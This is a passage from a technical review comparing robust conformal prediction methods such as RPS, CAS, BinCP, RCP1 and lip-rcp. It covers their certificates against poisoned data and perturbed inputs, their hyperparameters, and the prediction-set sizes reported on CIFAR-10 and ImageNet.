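3. The vote shares pass through a softmax, which gives each label a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its share. One minus this number serves as the nonconformity score.

One changed training example can alter at most one vote, or two if the attacker alters an image in a way that moves it to another part of the training data. The certificate finds a label's worst score after r_t changes by moving r_t votes, one at a time, from the label to a rival, and finds the best score by moving votes the other way. The same classifiers also score the calibration examples, so the threshold can change too. The certificate bounds each calibration score separately and compares the label's worst case with the threshold's worst case. This is conservative because a real attack would have to corrupt the same few classifiers for all images.

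RPS also uses a hash to split the calibration data into k_c parts. It computes a threshold and a prediction set from each part, and a label enters the final set if enough of these sets contain it. The required number comes from a binomial distribution. With 22 parts and a coverage target of 90%, the required majority is 18 of the 22 sets, or about 82%.

This high threshold can protect set size against more changes than coverage. Each change an attacker makes can affect at most one of the 22 sets. A label that appears in all of them survives four changes, because it remains in the required 18, but it may not survive five. To add a label that appears in none, the attacker has to change 18 sets. Coverage therefore cannot be guaranteed beyond four changes, while size guarantees can extend to 17. With 40 parts, a label must appear in 34 sets, and the limit for coverage rises only to six changes.

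To be usable for calibration, each part must also have at least 1/α − 1 examples, or nine at a 90% target, left after the attacker's deletions. For 22 equal parts, this means at least 198 examples before any allowance for deletions, and the number grows in proportion to k_c.

### A small gap in the coverage theorem

Scholten and Günnemann state that the vote preserves coverage of at least 1 − α on clean data. Their proof sketch treats the 22 sets as independent trials, each with at least a 90% probability of containing the true label. The thresholds are independent, but all 22 sets are for the same test image, and when that image is hard, most of them tend to miss the true label together.

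All the sets use the same score, so the vote is equivalent to a single threshold. A label appears in at least 18 of 22 sets exactly when its score is at most the fifth-lowest of the 22 thresholds. That threshold is usually below the average. With 1,000 examples in each part and no ties between scores, it gives average coverage of about 89.2%, so the theorem's guarantee is slightly too high. The shortfall is larger for smaller parts, though rounding the rank upwards offsets some of it. Measured coverage with 22 parts was 90.2%, but a defender who wants certainty could calibrate each part for a slightly higher target.

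### What RPS achieved

In their main experiments, Scholten and Günnemann used ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images, 9,000 test images and a target coverage of 90%. They trained with five random initialisations and used five calibration splits for each.

| Protected data | Parts | Coverage | Average set size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | k_c = 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | After 4 changes, over 93% of sets cannot lose a label; after 15, over 87% cannot gain one. |
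| Training | k_t = 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | After 4 changes, over 34% of sets cannot lose a label. |
| Both | k_t = 100, k_c = 40 | 92% | 3.41 | After 3 changes to each data set, over 31% of sets cannot lose a label. |

Protecting the calibration data barely affected the prediction sets. An average size of 0.94 means at least 6% of them were empty, which is normal for an accurate classifier with a 90% target. An empty set has no label to lose, so the 93% may include empty sets, which are useless. On CIFAR-100, the average size stayed below four labels with up to 26 calibration parts.

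Protecting the training data had much greater drawbacks. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 100 parts leaves about 500 for each classifier, and classifiers trained on so few images are less accurate. The sets more than tripled in size, and about two thirds of them still had no coverage guarantee after four changes. On CIFAR-100, the same split would leave each classifier about five images per class. Scholten and Günnemann acknowledge that the loss of accuracy on larger data sets is an open problem for RPS and for certified classification in general. RPS also has to run all 100 classifiers on every test image, so it needs about as much compute at inference as a smoothing method with 100 noisy copies.

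Splitting the training data into fewer parts gives each classifier more data but less protection against poisoning. With only two or three classifiers, coverage and prediction set size both jumped because the votes were too coarse to rank the labels. Four classifiers were enough to avoid this. Replacing the softmax with the raw vote shares also made the prediction sets too large, probably because all labels without votes then tie at the same score, and a threshold at that score admits them all.

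The certificates are defined for clean data that an attacker might change, but a defender's data may already be poisoned. They still apply because the clean data are within the permitted number of changes from the received data, but the certificates for size and coverage swap roles. If no permitted change could add a label to the prediction set built from the received data, then the clean data would not have added one either, so the attacker has not removed any label. Size reliability therefore protects coverage for this defender. This favours the calibration vote, which gives stronger guarantees for size, although the percentages in the table may not carry over to poisoned data.

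The rank shift is the better choice for a defender who cares only about average coverage and trusts the training data. With 1,000 calibration examples, moving from rank 901 to rank 905 restores the full 90% coverage after four changes. RPS is useful when the prediction set for a particular input has to stay the same, or when the training data are suspect.

### The poisoning column in the published comparison

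Massena and colleagues mark only CAS and lip-rcp "yes" for poisoning in their comparison. This shows which papers supplied a certificate, but the other methods can have one too. RSCP, RSCP+, VRCP, BinCP and RCP1 all set a threshold by rank, so a defender can raise the rank by k to guard against poisoning while keeping the guarantee against altered test inputs. The same step works for aPRCP, but its guarantee would still cover only random noise.

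Some of these methods can also use the radius r. RSCP's smoothed score changes by at most r/σ for any input, so the two-number comparison used for lip-rcp also works for RSCP, apart from RSCP's uncorrected sampling error. VRCP-C needs no change if the attacker alters only calibration images, each by at most r. The verifier's upper bound for a received image covers all images within r, including the clean one, so the threshold is already high enough. If the attacker can alter both calibration and test images by up to r, running the verifier with a radius of 2r covers both.

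The methods differ in how many altered examples they can tolerate, because some start from a higher rank. The table assumes 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target.

| Method | Rank without poisoning | Largest k before every label enters |
|---|---|---|
| VRCP, lip-rcp | 901 | 99 |
| RSCP+ (β = 0.001) | 903 | 97 |
| aPRCP (s = 0.05) | 951 | 49 |
| RCP1 (r = 0.25, σ = 0.5) | 964 | 36 |
| RCP1 (r = 0.50, σ = 0.5) | 990 | 10 |

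RCP1 leaves the fewest ranks for handling poisoning because it uses ranks to handle evasion, while the other methods bound scores instead. This makes RCP1 vulnerable to poisoning at large radii, although more calibration data would help.

A "yes" for calibration poisoning does not mean that a method also protects against poisoned training data. Neither CAS nor lip-rcp limits how much a poisoned training set can change an individual prediction set. RPS does, but it has no guarantee against altered test inputs.

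## Hyperparameters, extra data and demands on the model

The last column of the published comparison counts hyperparameters, the settings a user has to choose. aPRCP, CAS, VRCP and lip-rcp have the fewest, with two each, and RSCP+ has the most, with up to six. These counts only partly reflect how hard a method is to set up, because they do not follow one rule and they leave out requirements that take far more work than choosing a number, such as collecting extra labelled examples or training a new network.

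### What the user has to set

The table below leaves out the target coverage, the score and the limit on the attacker, because every method needs them. For the methods with a published count, the third column gives the settings that Massena and colleagues name. For BinCP, RCP1 and RPS, it gives the settings from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | Published count | Listed settings | Settings left out |
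|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP | 3 | σ, n_mc | |
| RSCP+ | 4 | σ, n_mc, margin error β | |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 6 | as RSCP+, plus temperature T, bias b, number of held-out examples | |
| RSCP+ with RCT | 6 | as RSCP+, plus a training temperature and two settings for the size penalty | noisy copies per training image |
| aPRCP | 2 | s | number of random perturbations |
| CAS | 2 | σ, n_mc | total error η, cut-offs |
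| VRCP | 2 | choice of verifier, any settings of the score | |
| lip-rcp | 2 | temperature T, bias b | four training settings |
| BinCP | none | σ, n_mc, total error η, and either the share p or the cut-off t | |
| RCP1 | none | σ | |
| RPS | none | number of training parts k_t, number of calibration parts k_c | |

For RSCP, plain RSCP+ and aPRCP, the published count is one higher than the number of listed settings. For aPRCP, the number of random perturbations would explain the difference. RSCP has no obvious third setting. The choice of score or the target coverage could be counted, but that would raise the figure for CAS too. The published count of six for RSCP+ matches the list if the user adds either PTT or RCT, but adding both brings the total to nine.

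The list is also inconsistent. It includes β for RSCP+ but not η for CAS, although both set how often the estimated bounds may fail. It includes the training settings of RCT but not those of lip-rcp. Counting the omitted settings, CAS has four and lip-rcp has six. VRCP has only one if the score is one minus the probability, as in the experiments by Jeary and colleagues, because that score has no settings of its own.

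Choosing these settings badly usually makes the prediction sets larger without breaking the coverage guarantee. The exceptions are RSCP and aPRCP, whose coverage can fall below the target with too few samples.

### How much noise to add

In the smoothing methods, the noise level σ has the largest effect. More noise limits the attacker's influence but blurs the image. The table shows BinCP's average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with APS scores and a 90% coverage target, taken from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*.

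| Radius r | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.53 | 1.89 | 2.48 |
| 0.25 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 2.99 |
| 0.37 | 10 | 3.05 | 3.30 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 3.73 | 3.66 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 4.58 |

The sets become trivial once the radius reaches about three times σ. At r = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, an attacker could lower a label's share of passing copies from 60% to 0.3%, so BinCP has to accept any label that might have a share of 0.3%. Even with 2,000 noisy copies, BinCP cannot rule out a share that small for a label with no passing copies.

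Choosing σ too small is worse than choosing it too large. At r = 0.37, the sets are a quarter of a label larger on average with σ = 0.50 than with σ = 0.25, but σ = 0.12 makes them useless. A defender who is unsure about the radius is therefore safer with a larger σ.

The rule of thumb σ = 2r, which Gendler and colleagues suggested for RSCP, gave CAS larger prediction sets than σ = r in these experiments. At r = 0.25, CAS returned 2.90 labels with σ = 0.25 and 3.30 with σ = 0.50. At r = 0.12, it returned 1.94 with σ = 0.12 and 2.31 with σ = 0.25. Massena and colleagues used σ = 2r in all their smoothing experiments and did not tune it because CAS is slow to run. They acknowledge that tuning could have improved its results.

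The number of noisy copies needs no tuning, since more copies give tighter bounds and the only limit is computing time. The error settings β and η matter little. With 256 copies, raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 narrows the RSCP+ margin from 0.116 to 0.095 but moves the threshold from rank 903 to rank 921 of 1,000. The BinCP paper reports that small changes to the share p around 0.6 do not affect the results on images.

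### Temperature and bias

PTT and lip-rcp both use a sigmoid with a temperature T and a bias b, but T and b have different roles in the two methods. PTT applies the sigmoid to ranks among held-out examples and sets b to the target coverage.

The effect of the temperature depends on the number of held-out examples. With the published settings of T = 1/400 and 500 examples, ranks rise in steps of 0.002, and the transformed scores around the middle are 0.31, 0.50 and 0.69. With 100 examples, the steps are five times as large and the same scores become 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98. Many images then tie, because all base scores between two neighbouring held-out scores receive the same rank. When *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* repeated the experiment with about 200 held-out examples, it broke such ties by adding small random numbers.

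Lip-rcp applies its sigmoid directly to the network's raw outputs, so it needs no held-out examples. The sigmoid's T and b matter only if the defender uses the looser bound, which adds the constant M to the threshold. Adding M lowers the raw-output cut-off between accepted and rejected labels. With T = 0.1 and a radius r = 0.03, if b lies exactly at the original cut-off, the drop is 0.030, which is what the attack requires. If b lies 0.15 above the original cut-off, the drop is 0.062, as if the radius were about twice as large.

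With the tighter bound, T and b cancel out, so the two hyperparameters in the published count have no effect on the prediction sets.

### Softmax or sigmoid scores

Massena and colleagues compared the sigmoid score with the usual one based on softmax probabilities. Both comparisons used CIFAR-10 and a 90% target.

| Setting | Network | Softmax: coverage | Softmax: set size | Sigmoid: coverage | Sigmoid: set size |
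|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, r = 0.03 | 1-Lipschitz VGG | 95.6% | 2.38 | 94.9% | 1.72 |
| Ordinary | ResNet50 | 90.04% | 1.088 | 90.28% | 1.144 |

Compared with the softmax score, the sigmoid score gave 28% smaller sets with the robustness adjustment and 5% larger sets without it. A plausible reason for the smaller sets is that the softmax bound has to cover shifts in all the outputs, while the sigmoid bound has to cover a shift in only one.

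The reversal in the ordinary setting is weaker evidence, because the two rows use different networks. The raw outputs of a Lipschitz network might be easier to compare between images than those of a ResNet50, in which case the sigmoid score could do better on the VGG even at r = 0. The temperature T may also matter. Changing it doesn't affect how the sigmoid score ranks pairs of images and labels, but it can change how softmax ranks a label on one image against a label on another, so a different temperature might narrow the gap at r = 0.03.

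### Why tuning needs separate data

The coverage proof assumes that one fixed function produces all the scores. If the defender tries several settings on the calibration set and keeps the one that gives the smallest prediction sets, the function depends on the calibration examples but not on the test example, so their scores are no longer exchangeable.

The selection favours settings whose thresholds are low by chance. If ten settings work equally well and their thresholds vary independently, the lowest threshold gives an expected coverage of about 88.5% with 1,000 calibration examples and about 86.8% with 200, instead of 90%. Real settings share the same calibration images, so their thresholds tend to move together and less coverage is lost, but the guarantee no longer holds.

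PTT needs separate data even if the defender tunes nothing. If it ranked scores among the calibration examples, each calibration score would be part of the set it was ranked against, but the test score would not. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* therefore ranks both calibration and test scores among the held-out examples.

Examples used for PTT are no longer available for calibration, so a defender with 700 labelled images who uses 500 for PTT has 200 left. Average coverage still meets the target, but the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets rises from about 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

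*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* argues that using 5,250 of the 10,000 test images for tuning and calibration, as the PTT experiments do, is unrealistic when labels are scarce. Only 500 of those images were for PTT, though, so the criticism applies mainly to the size of the calibration set.

A defender can avoid the split by fixing the settings in advance, for example σ = r or b = 1 − α. The defender can also safely choose settings on the training data, including the training settings of lip-rcp and RCT, as long as the choice is final before anyone looks at the calibration examples.

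### What each method requires of the model

| What the defender needs | Methods | Practical condition for small sets |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs for all labels on any submitted input | RSCP, RSCP+, CAS, BinCP, RCP1, aPRCP | A classifier that works on noisy inputs |
| The network's weights | VRCP | A small network whose layers the verifier supports |
| A known Lipschitz constant | lip-rcp | A network trained under the constraint |
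| Control over training | RPS, against poisoned training data | Enough data to train many classifiers |

The methods in the first row can use a model that runs on someone else's server. The server may round or clip the noisy images, because the smoothing bound treats this as part of the model, but it has to return a value for every label. If the server charges per query, the defender pays for every noisy copy, so BinCP with 150 copies costs 150 times as much per input as RCP1.

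The guarantee holds for any classifier, but small prediction sets usually require one trained with noise. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* tested the effect of using different noise in training and smoothing. The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for r = 0.25 and a 90% coverage target, with BinCP first and CAS second.

| Noise in training | Smoothing with σ = 0.12 | Smoothing with σ = 0.25 | Smoothing with σ = 0.50 |
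|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.37 / 7.08 | 6.32 / 10 | 9.22 / 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.91 / 9.51 | 2.39 / 2.79 | 7.52 / 10 |
| 0.50 | 3.55 / 9.33 | 3.25 / 4.10 | 2.84 / 3.27 |

The paper concludes that BinCP works well despite a mismatch between training and smoothing noise, and that CAS is more sensitive to it. For BinCP, this is true only when smoothing adds less noise than training did. When smoothing added more, its prediction sets grew to between six and nine of the ten labels. The proof allows "any black-box model", but one trained without noise should do badly in practice for the same reason.

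Removing the noise before classification lets the defender keep an ordinary classifier, but every noisy copy then has to pass through a second large network. The main pipeline of *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* uses a diffusion model for this step.

VRCP does not require special training, but it cannot be used with most large networks a defender might already have. Lip-rcp usually requires training a new network, which involves additional hyperparameters. Massena and colleagues trained theirs with the hinge Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss, designed to promote robustness. On CIFAR-10, besides the number of epochs, they set a margin of 0.6, a loss temperature of 5 and a weight of 0.975 to balance the two parts of the loss. On TinyImageNet, they kept the temperature and weight but halved the margin.

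The margin is directly linked to the attack radius. If an attack of radius r can move each output by at most r, and the true label's output exceeds every other output by 0.6, then no attack within a radius of 0.3 can change which label comes first. A larger margin is therefore meant to protect against stronger attacks, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

The choice of network can change the size of the prediction sets more than T and b can. The Lipschitz network in the poisoning experiment returned 2.07 labels on average without any robustness adjustment, while the VGG returned 1.72 with it at r = 0.03. The two networks probably differ in more than their training settings, but a defender who trains a Lipschitz network has to make all of these choices.

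### What a count of hyperparameters leaves out

The number of settings in a method doesn't show how many need careful tuning. BinCP has four, but p = 0.6 is workable for images, η hardly matters, and computing time determines n_mc, so only σ needs careful thought. RCP1's only setting is also σ, so the two methods are about equally easy to set up in this respect.

The count of settings also leaves out labelled data. RCP1 has only one setting, but its calibration set has to grow quickly with r/σ, whereas PTT has two more settings and needs a few hundred held-out examples. For a defender who pays experts to label medical images, this difference in data matters far more than the two extra settings.

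The largest omission is what a method requires of the model. With the tighter bound, lip-rcp has no settings to tune after training, but it is the most demanding method for a defender who already has a good classifier, because they usually have to replace it. A defender who has to train a network anyway gives up much less, mainly the freedom to use architectures such as transformers.

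## Prediction-set size in direct comparisons

The network often affects prediction-set size more than the robust method does. This complicates the published comparisons, because most of them use a different network for each method. In one paper, lip-rcp returns smaller sets than CAS on CIFAR-10. In another, CAS at twice the radius returns smaller sets than either method did in the first.

Measured coverage helps separate the method's effect on set size from the network's. A loose bound admits more labels than are needed for the guarantee, so the sets cover clean images more often than the target rate. If two methods reach the same coverage but one returns larger sets, the difference more likely comes from a classifier or score that separates the labels less well.

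### lip-rcp against CAS

In one test, Massena and colleagues used the same network for all methods. They trained a Lipschitz network with 10.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10, used an ℓ2 radius of 0.03, and averaged the results over ten runs. They don't state the target coverage for this test but use 90% in their other comparisons.

| Method | Noisy copies | Coverage | Average set size | Time per run |
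|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 1,024 | 94.6% | 2.30 | 2,615 s |
| lip-rcp | none | 92.8% | 1.89 | 10 s |
| VRCP | none | out of memory | out of memory | none |

With the same network, lip-rcp's sets were 18% smaller and its coverage was closer to 90%, so its bound was tighter in practice.

The smoothing bound itself is probably not the reason. CAS accounts for an attack that shifts the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. If an output can change by at most 1 per unit of input, this shift moves each percentile of its noisy values by at most r, the same limit that lip-rcp uses. For a score that depends on a single output, CAS with unlimited copies and closely spaced cut-offs would therefore have a bound at least as tight as lip-rcp's.

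With 1,024 noisy copies, CAS also has to allow for sampling error. If the test used 4,750 calibration images and a total permitted error of 0.001, the margin on each share of noisy copies would be about 0.09, compared with about 0.03 for 10,000 copies. The untuned σ of 0.06 may also have enlarged the sets.

The ImageNet test used a radius of 0.02 and a 90% coverage target. Lip-rcp returned 111 labels on average, with 97.4% coverage, while CAS returned all 1,000. CAS ran on only 500 images because it is slow, while lip-rcp ran on 50,000. The difference in sample size does not explain the gap, because lip-rcp returned 118.5 labels on average when Massena and colleagues ran it on 500 images.

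The two methods used different networks on ImageNet. CAS used a ResNet50 trained the standard way, without added noise, but the noise at σ = 0.04 is slight enough that this network can probably handle it. CAS also returned every label in the BinCP experiments, which used a noise-trained network and 2,000 copies, so its correction for sampling error is a more likely cause of the full sets than the network. The ImageNet result shows that lip-rcp outperforms CAS at the number of copies tested, but it is little evidence about BinCP or RCP1, which the test did not include.

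Massena and colleagues also report smaller sets for lip-rcp than for its competitors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, averaged over 25 random splits. They used separate networks for the different methods in those comparisons and took some of the VRCP results from the VRCP paper.

### Small radii on CIFAR-10

The next table lists results from several papers for radii up to 0.06. The target coverage is 90%, assuming the shared-network test used it too. A set that is robust at 0.06 is also robust at 0.03, so the requirement was stricter for methods tested at 0.06.

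| Method | Radius | Network | Noisy copies | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRCP-I | 0.03 | small convolutional | none | 98.6% | 4.45 |
| CAS | 0.03 | Lipschitz, 10.7 million parameters | 1,024 | 94.6% | 2.30 |
| lip-rcp | 0.03 | Lipschitz, 10.7 million parameters | none | 92.8% | 1.89 |
| lip-rcp | 0.03 | Lipschitz, 25 million parameters | none | 94.9% | 1.72 |
| RCP1 (σ = 0.25) | 0.06 | noise-trained ResNet | 1 | 93.6% | 2.16 |
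| CAS (σ = 0.12) | 0.06 | noise-trained ResNet-110 | 2,000 | 95.0% | 1.58 |
| BinCP (σ = 0.12) | 0.06 | noise-trained ResNet-110 | 2,000 | 94.2% | 1.48 |

The last two rows, from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), contradict the general claim that lip-rcp gives the smallest sets. CAS gave larger sets than lip-rcp on the shared Lipschitz network, but it returned only 1.58 labels at twice the radius when it had a noise-trained network and about twice as many copies. That experiment also used only 100 to 250 calibration images, so CAS divided its permitted error among fewer bounds. With 200 images and a total error of 0.001, the margin on each bound is about 0.06 instead of 0.09.

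CAS on the ResNet-110 and lip-rcp on the larger Lipschitz network had almost the same coverage, 95.0% and 94.9%, but CAS returned slightly smaller sets. This suggests that the ResNet-110 distinguished the classes better, even with noise. Lipschitz networks tend to be less accurate (72.6% for the one in the poisoning experiment), so the ordinary sets to which lip-rcp applies its small adjustment are already larger than those an accurate unconstrained classifier would produce.

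VRCP-I's coverage of 98.6%, which Jeary and colleagues measured on attacked images in 2024, suggests a loose bound as well as a weak classifier. The BinCP paper reports sets less than half as large as VRCP's 4.45 labels at r = 0.02. It says VRCP used that radius too, but Jeary and colleagues used 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, since BinCP's sets at r = 0.06 were still only a third as large as VRCP's. But the methods also used different classifiers, a ResNet-110 for BinCP and a network with a few convolutional layers for VRCP.

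*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) compares RCP1 with VRCP and lip-rcp at small radii on CIFAR-10. RCP1 gave the smallest sets at both 90% and 95% target coverage. It ran on the paper's main pipeline of a diffusion model and a vision transformer. The transformer, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, classified 97.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The results for VRCP and lip-rcp came from their own papers, which used much less accurate networks.

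The comparison therefore supports RCP1 for a defender who already has such a transformer, which neither VRCP nor lip-rcp could readily use. It doesn't show that RCP1 would return smaller sets if the methods used similar networks. With the noise-trained ResNet, RCP1 returned 2.16 labels at r = 0.06, while lip-rcp returned 1.72 at r = 0.03. Halving both RCP1's radius and its noise would leave the calibration level almost unchanged and make the images easier to classify, so RCP1 should return fewer than 2.16 labels at r = 0.03, but it's unclear whether it would return fewer than 1.72.

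The three methods also differ in speed, although the paper treats each as needing one model run per input. Running the transformer pipeline once takes far more computation than a pass through a small Lipschitz network, and VRCP-I also needs the verifier.

### RCP1, BinCP and CAS at larger radii

Smoothing methods can cover much larger radii, where the number of noisy copies has a clearer effect. The table below shows average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target and σ = 0.5. All three methods used noise-trained ResNets from the same source. The BinCP sizes for 60 to 200 copies are RCP1's averages plus the differences reported in the RCP1 paper. The last two columns come from the BinCP paper.

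| Radius | RCP1, 1 copy | BinCP, 60 copies | BinCP, 100 copies | BinCP, 200 copies | BinCP, 2,000 copies | CAS, 2,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.68 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| 0.25 | 3.74 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.84 | 3.27 |
| 0.50 | 5.30 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.52 | 4.22 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 4.29 | 5.71 |

At small radii, RCP1 gains speed with little increase in set size. At r = 0.06 its sets were 10% larger than those of BinCP with 2,000 copies and slightly smaller than those of CAS with 2,000. Its sets were 32% larger than BinCP's at r = 0.25 and 51% larger at r = 0.50. At r = 0.75 RCP1 returned every label, because its calibration set was too small for that radius.

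*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* describes RCP1's prediction sets as similar in size to those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies. The match depends on σ, however, and comparing the two methods at the same σ can favour RCP1. At r = 0.25, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 reduced RCP1's set size from 4.18 labels to 3.74, but increased that of BinCP with 2,000 copies from 2.39 to 2.84.

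The difference arises because less noise raises the calibration level for RCP1 but not for BinCP. If each method uses whichever of the two noise levels gives it smaller sets, BinCP needs about 200 copies to match RCP1 at r = 0.06, about 90 at r = 0.25 and about 100 at r = 0.50. With more copies, BinCP returns smaller sets. The RCP1 paper acknowledges this and presents its method as an alternative for when computing power is limited.

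RCP1's average set size also varies between calibration sets. At r = 0.25 and σ = 0.50, its standard deviation was 0.53 labels over 100 random calibration sets. The mean over those sets is fairly precise, but a defender has only one calibration set and could easily end up with an average of 3.2 or 4.3 labels.

BinCP produces smaller prediction sets than CAS, but the difference is less than its need for fewer copies might suggest. At a 90% target with 2,000 copies, BinCP's sets were between 12% and 25% smaller in the table. The gap was larger with σ = 0.25, where CAS's sets averaged 7.82 labels at r = 0.50 and BinCP's averaged 3.48. In earlier tests, from 2024, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that CAS improved on RSCP for every data set they used.

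### ImageNet and the problem with averages

RCP1's ImageNet results include a test with a ResNet, which makes the comparison with lip-rcp less dependent on a large transformer. RCP1 returned 14.0 labels on average at r = 0.06, while lip-rcp returned 111 at r = 0.02. Both methods targeted 90% coverage and needed one model run per image. In this case, RCP1 gave much smaller sets at three times the radius, but its guarantee for individual inputs is weaker.

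The two networks still differ, and coverage suggests that this matters. Lip-rcp covered 97.4% of the images. RCP1 covered 96.4% with 34 labels at r = 0.25 and 97.9% with 58 labels at r = 0.37. At about the same coverage, RCP1's sets were roughly half the size of lip-rcp's or smaller. A tighter bound could not explain that part of the gap. The ResNet was apparently better at ranking the true label near the top, even on noisy images.

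With 1,000 classes, however, an average set size says little about how useful the sets are. Lip-rcp's average of 111 labels could come from at least two very different patterns:

- Every image gets a set of 111 labels. A person who needs to identify the object learns that it belongs to one of 111 classes, which is rarely enough to act on.
- About 89% of images get a single label and the other 11% get all 1,000. The average is again 111, but the system answers most queries outright and in effect declines to answer the rest.

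The second pattern would be far more useful, even if more images received all 1,000 labels. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* gives an example in which half the sets contain one label and half contain all 1,000. The average is about 500, but this may still be better than returning 100 labels for every image. Massena and colleagues report only the average set size and the coverage for ImageNet, so their result could lie anywhere between the two patterns.

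The paper also reports the share of small sets for RCP1. The next table gives RCP1's ImageNet results with the ResNet. The measured coverage matches the calibration levels for σ = 0.5.

| Radius | Coverage | Average set size | At most 1 label | At most 5 labels | At most 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 92.1% | 14.0 | 13.9% | 43.0% | 62.6% |
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 18.2 | 12.0% | 38.3% | 56.0% |
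| 0.25 | 96.4% | 34.0 | 8.2% | 28.8% | 43.2% |
| 0.37 | 97.9% | 57.8 | 5.8% | 21.9% | 33.7% |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 98.5 | 3.6% | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 275 | 1.2% | 6.3% | 11.5% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At r = 0.06, most sets had ten labels or fewer, but a minority of large sets raised the average to 14. At r = 0.25, 43.2% of sets had at most ten labels. The average was 34, so the remaining sets must have averaged between 52 and 60 labels. A user who can work with at most five labels would get a usable set for 29% of images at r = 0.25 and 16% at r = 0.50.

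A method could produce a high share of small sets that omit the true label, so the researchers also checked coverage within the small sets. It was above the 90% target in every set-up. RCP1's share of small sets fell between those of BinCP with 64 copies and BinCP with 128. Zargarbashi and colleagues mention a related measure, the proportion of sets that contain only the true label.

### Why the papers disagree

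The papers measure different things partly because they use different radii. Massena et al. and Jeary et al. tested ℓ2 radii of 0.02 and 0.03, while the smoothing papers test radii up to 0.75 or more. At r = 0.03, the attack on VRCP's CIFAR-10 network lowered ordinary coverage by only about two percentage points. Defending against an attack this weak should require only slightly larger sets, so differences between classifiers can easily outweigh differences between tight bounds. At r = 0.25 and above, the bounds must allow for much larger changes, so the size of the adjustment matters more.

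Massena and colleagues leave larger radii to future work. Lip-rcp lowers its cut-off on the raw output by an amount proportional to the radius, so moving from 0.03 to 0.25 lowers it about eight times as much. The effect on set size depends on how many labels lie just below the original cut-off. The results at 0.03 therefore do not show how lip-rcp would compare with BinCP at 0.25.

Other settings also change set sizes enough to reverse a ranking. Each row below changes one setting on CIFAR-10.

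| Setting changed | Method and conditions | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Target from 90% to 95% | CAS, r = 0.25, σ = 0.25, 2,000 copies | 2.79 to 6.75 |
| Target from 90% to 95% | BinCP, r = 0.25, σ = 0.25, 2,000 copies | 2.39 to 3.30 |
| Noise in training and smoothing from 0.12 to 0.25 | CAS, r = 0.25, 90% target, 2,000 copies | 7.08 to 2.79 |
| Copies from 100 to 2,000 | BinCP, r = 0.25, σ = 0.50, 90% target | 4.2 to 2.84 |
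| Score from one minus the probability to APS | RCP1, r = 0.25, σ = 0.50, 90% target | 3.70 to 3.89 |

The target coverage affects CAS more than the other methods. A 95% target places the threshold among the scores of badly classified images, which are close to 1. The margin for sampling error probably pushes the threshold so high that most labels enter the prediction set. The BinCP paper says that its standard set-up, with 2,000 copies and a 90% target, favours CAS, and the 95% results support this. But a comparison with fewer copies, such as the 1,024 used by Massena and colleagues, puts CAS at a disadvantage in the same way as a 95% target.

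The amount of labelled data may explain another disagreement, over RSCP+. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) reported an average set size of 1.95 labels for RSCP+ with PTT on CIFAR-10, using 1,024 copies and r/σ = 0.5. BinCP produced the same average with 2,000 copies at almost the same ratio (r = 0.12 and σ = 0.25). In the BinCP paper's direct comparison, however, BinCP gave smaller sets than RSCP+. That comparison used about 380 labelled images, while Yan, Romano and Weng used 5,250.

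The BinCP paper also reports that, at larger radii, BinCP gave slightly smaller sets with the PTT score than with the one-minus-probability score. Part of the difference between RSCP+ and BinCP therefore comes from the score, which a defender can combine with either method.

Each of these comparisons also comes from a paper that introduces one of the competing methods. CAS, BinCP and RCP1 share two authors, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, who know how to set up the older methods but have an interest in the newest one doing well. Massena and colleagues left CAS's σ untuned, and the RCP1 paper compared its transformer with much weaker networks. The shared-network test by Massena and colleagues avoids unequal classifiers by running each method on the same Lipschitz network, but it leaves out BinCP and RCP1, which could also run on that network unchanged.
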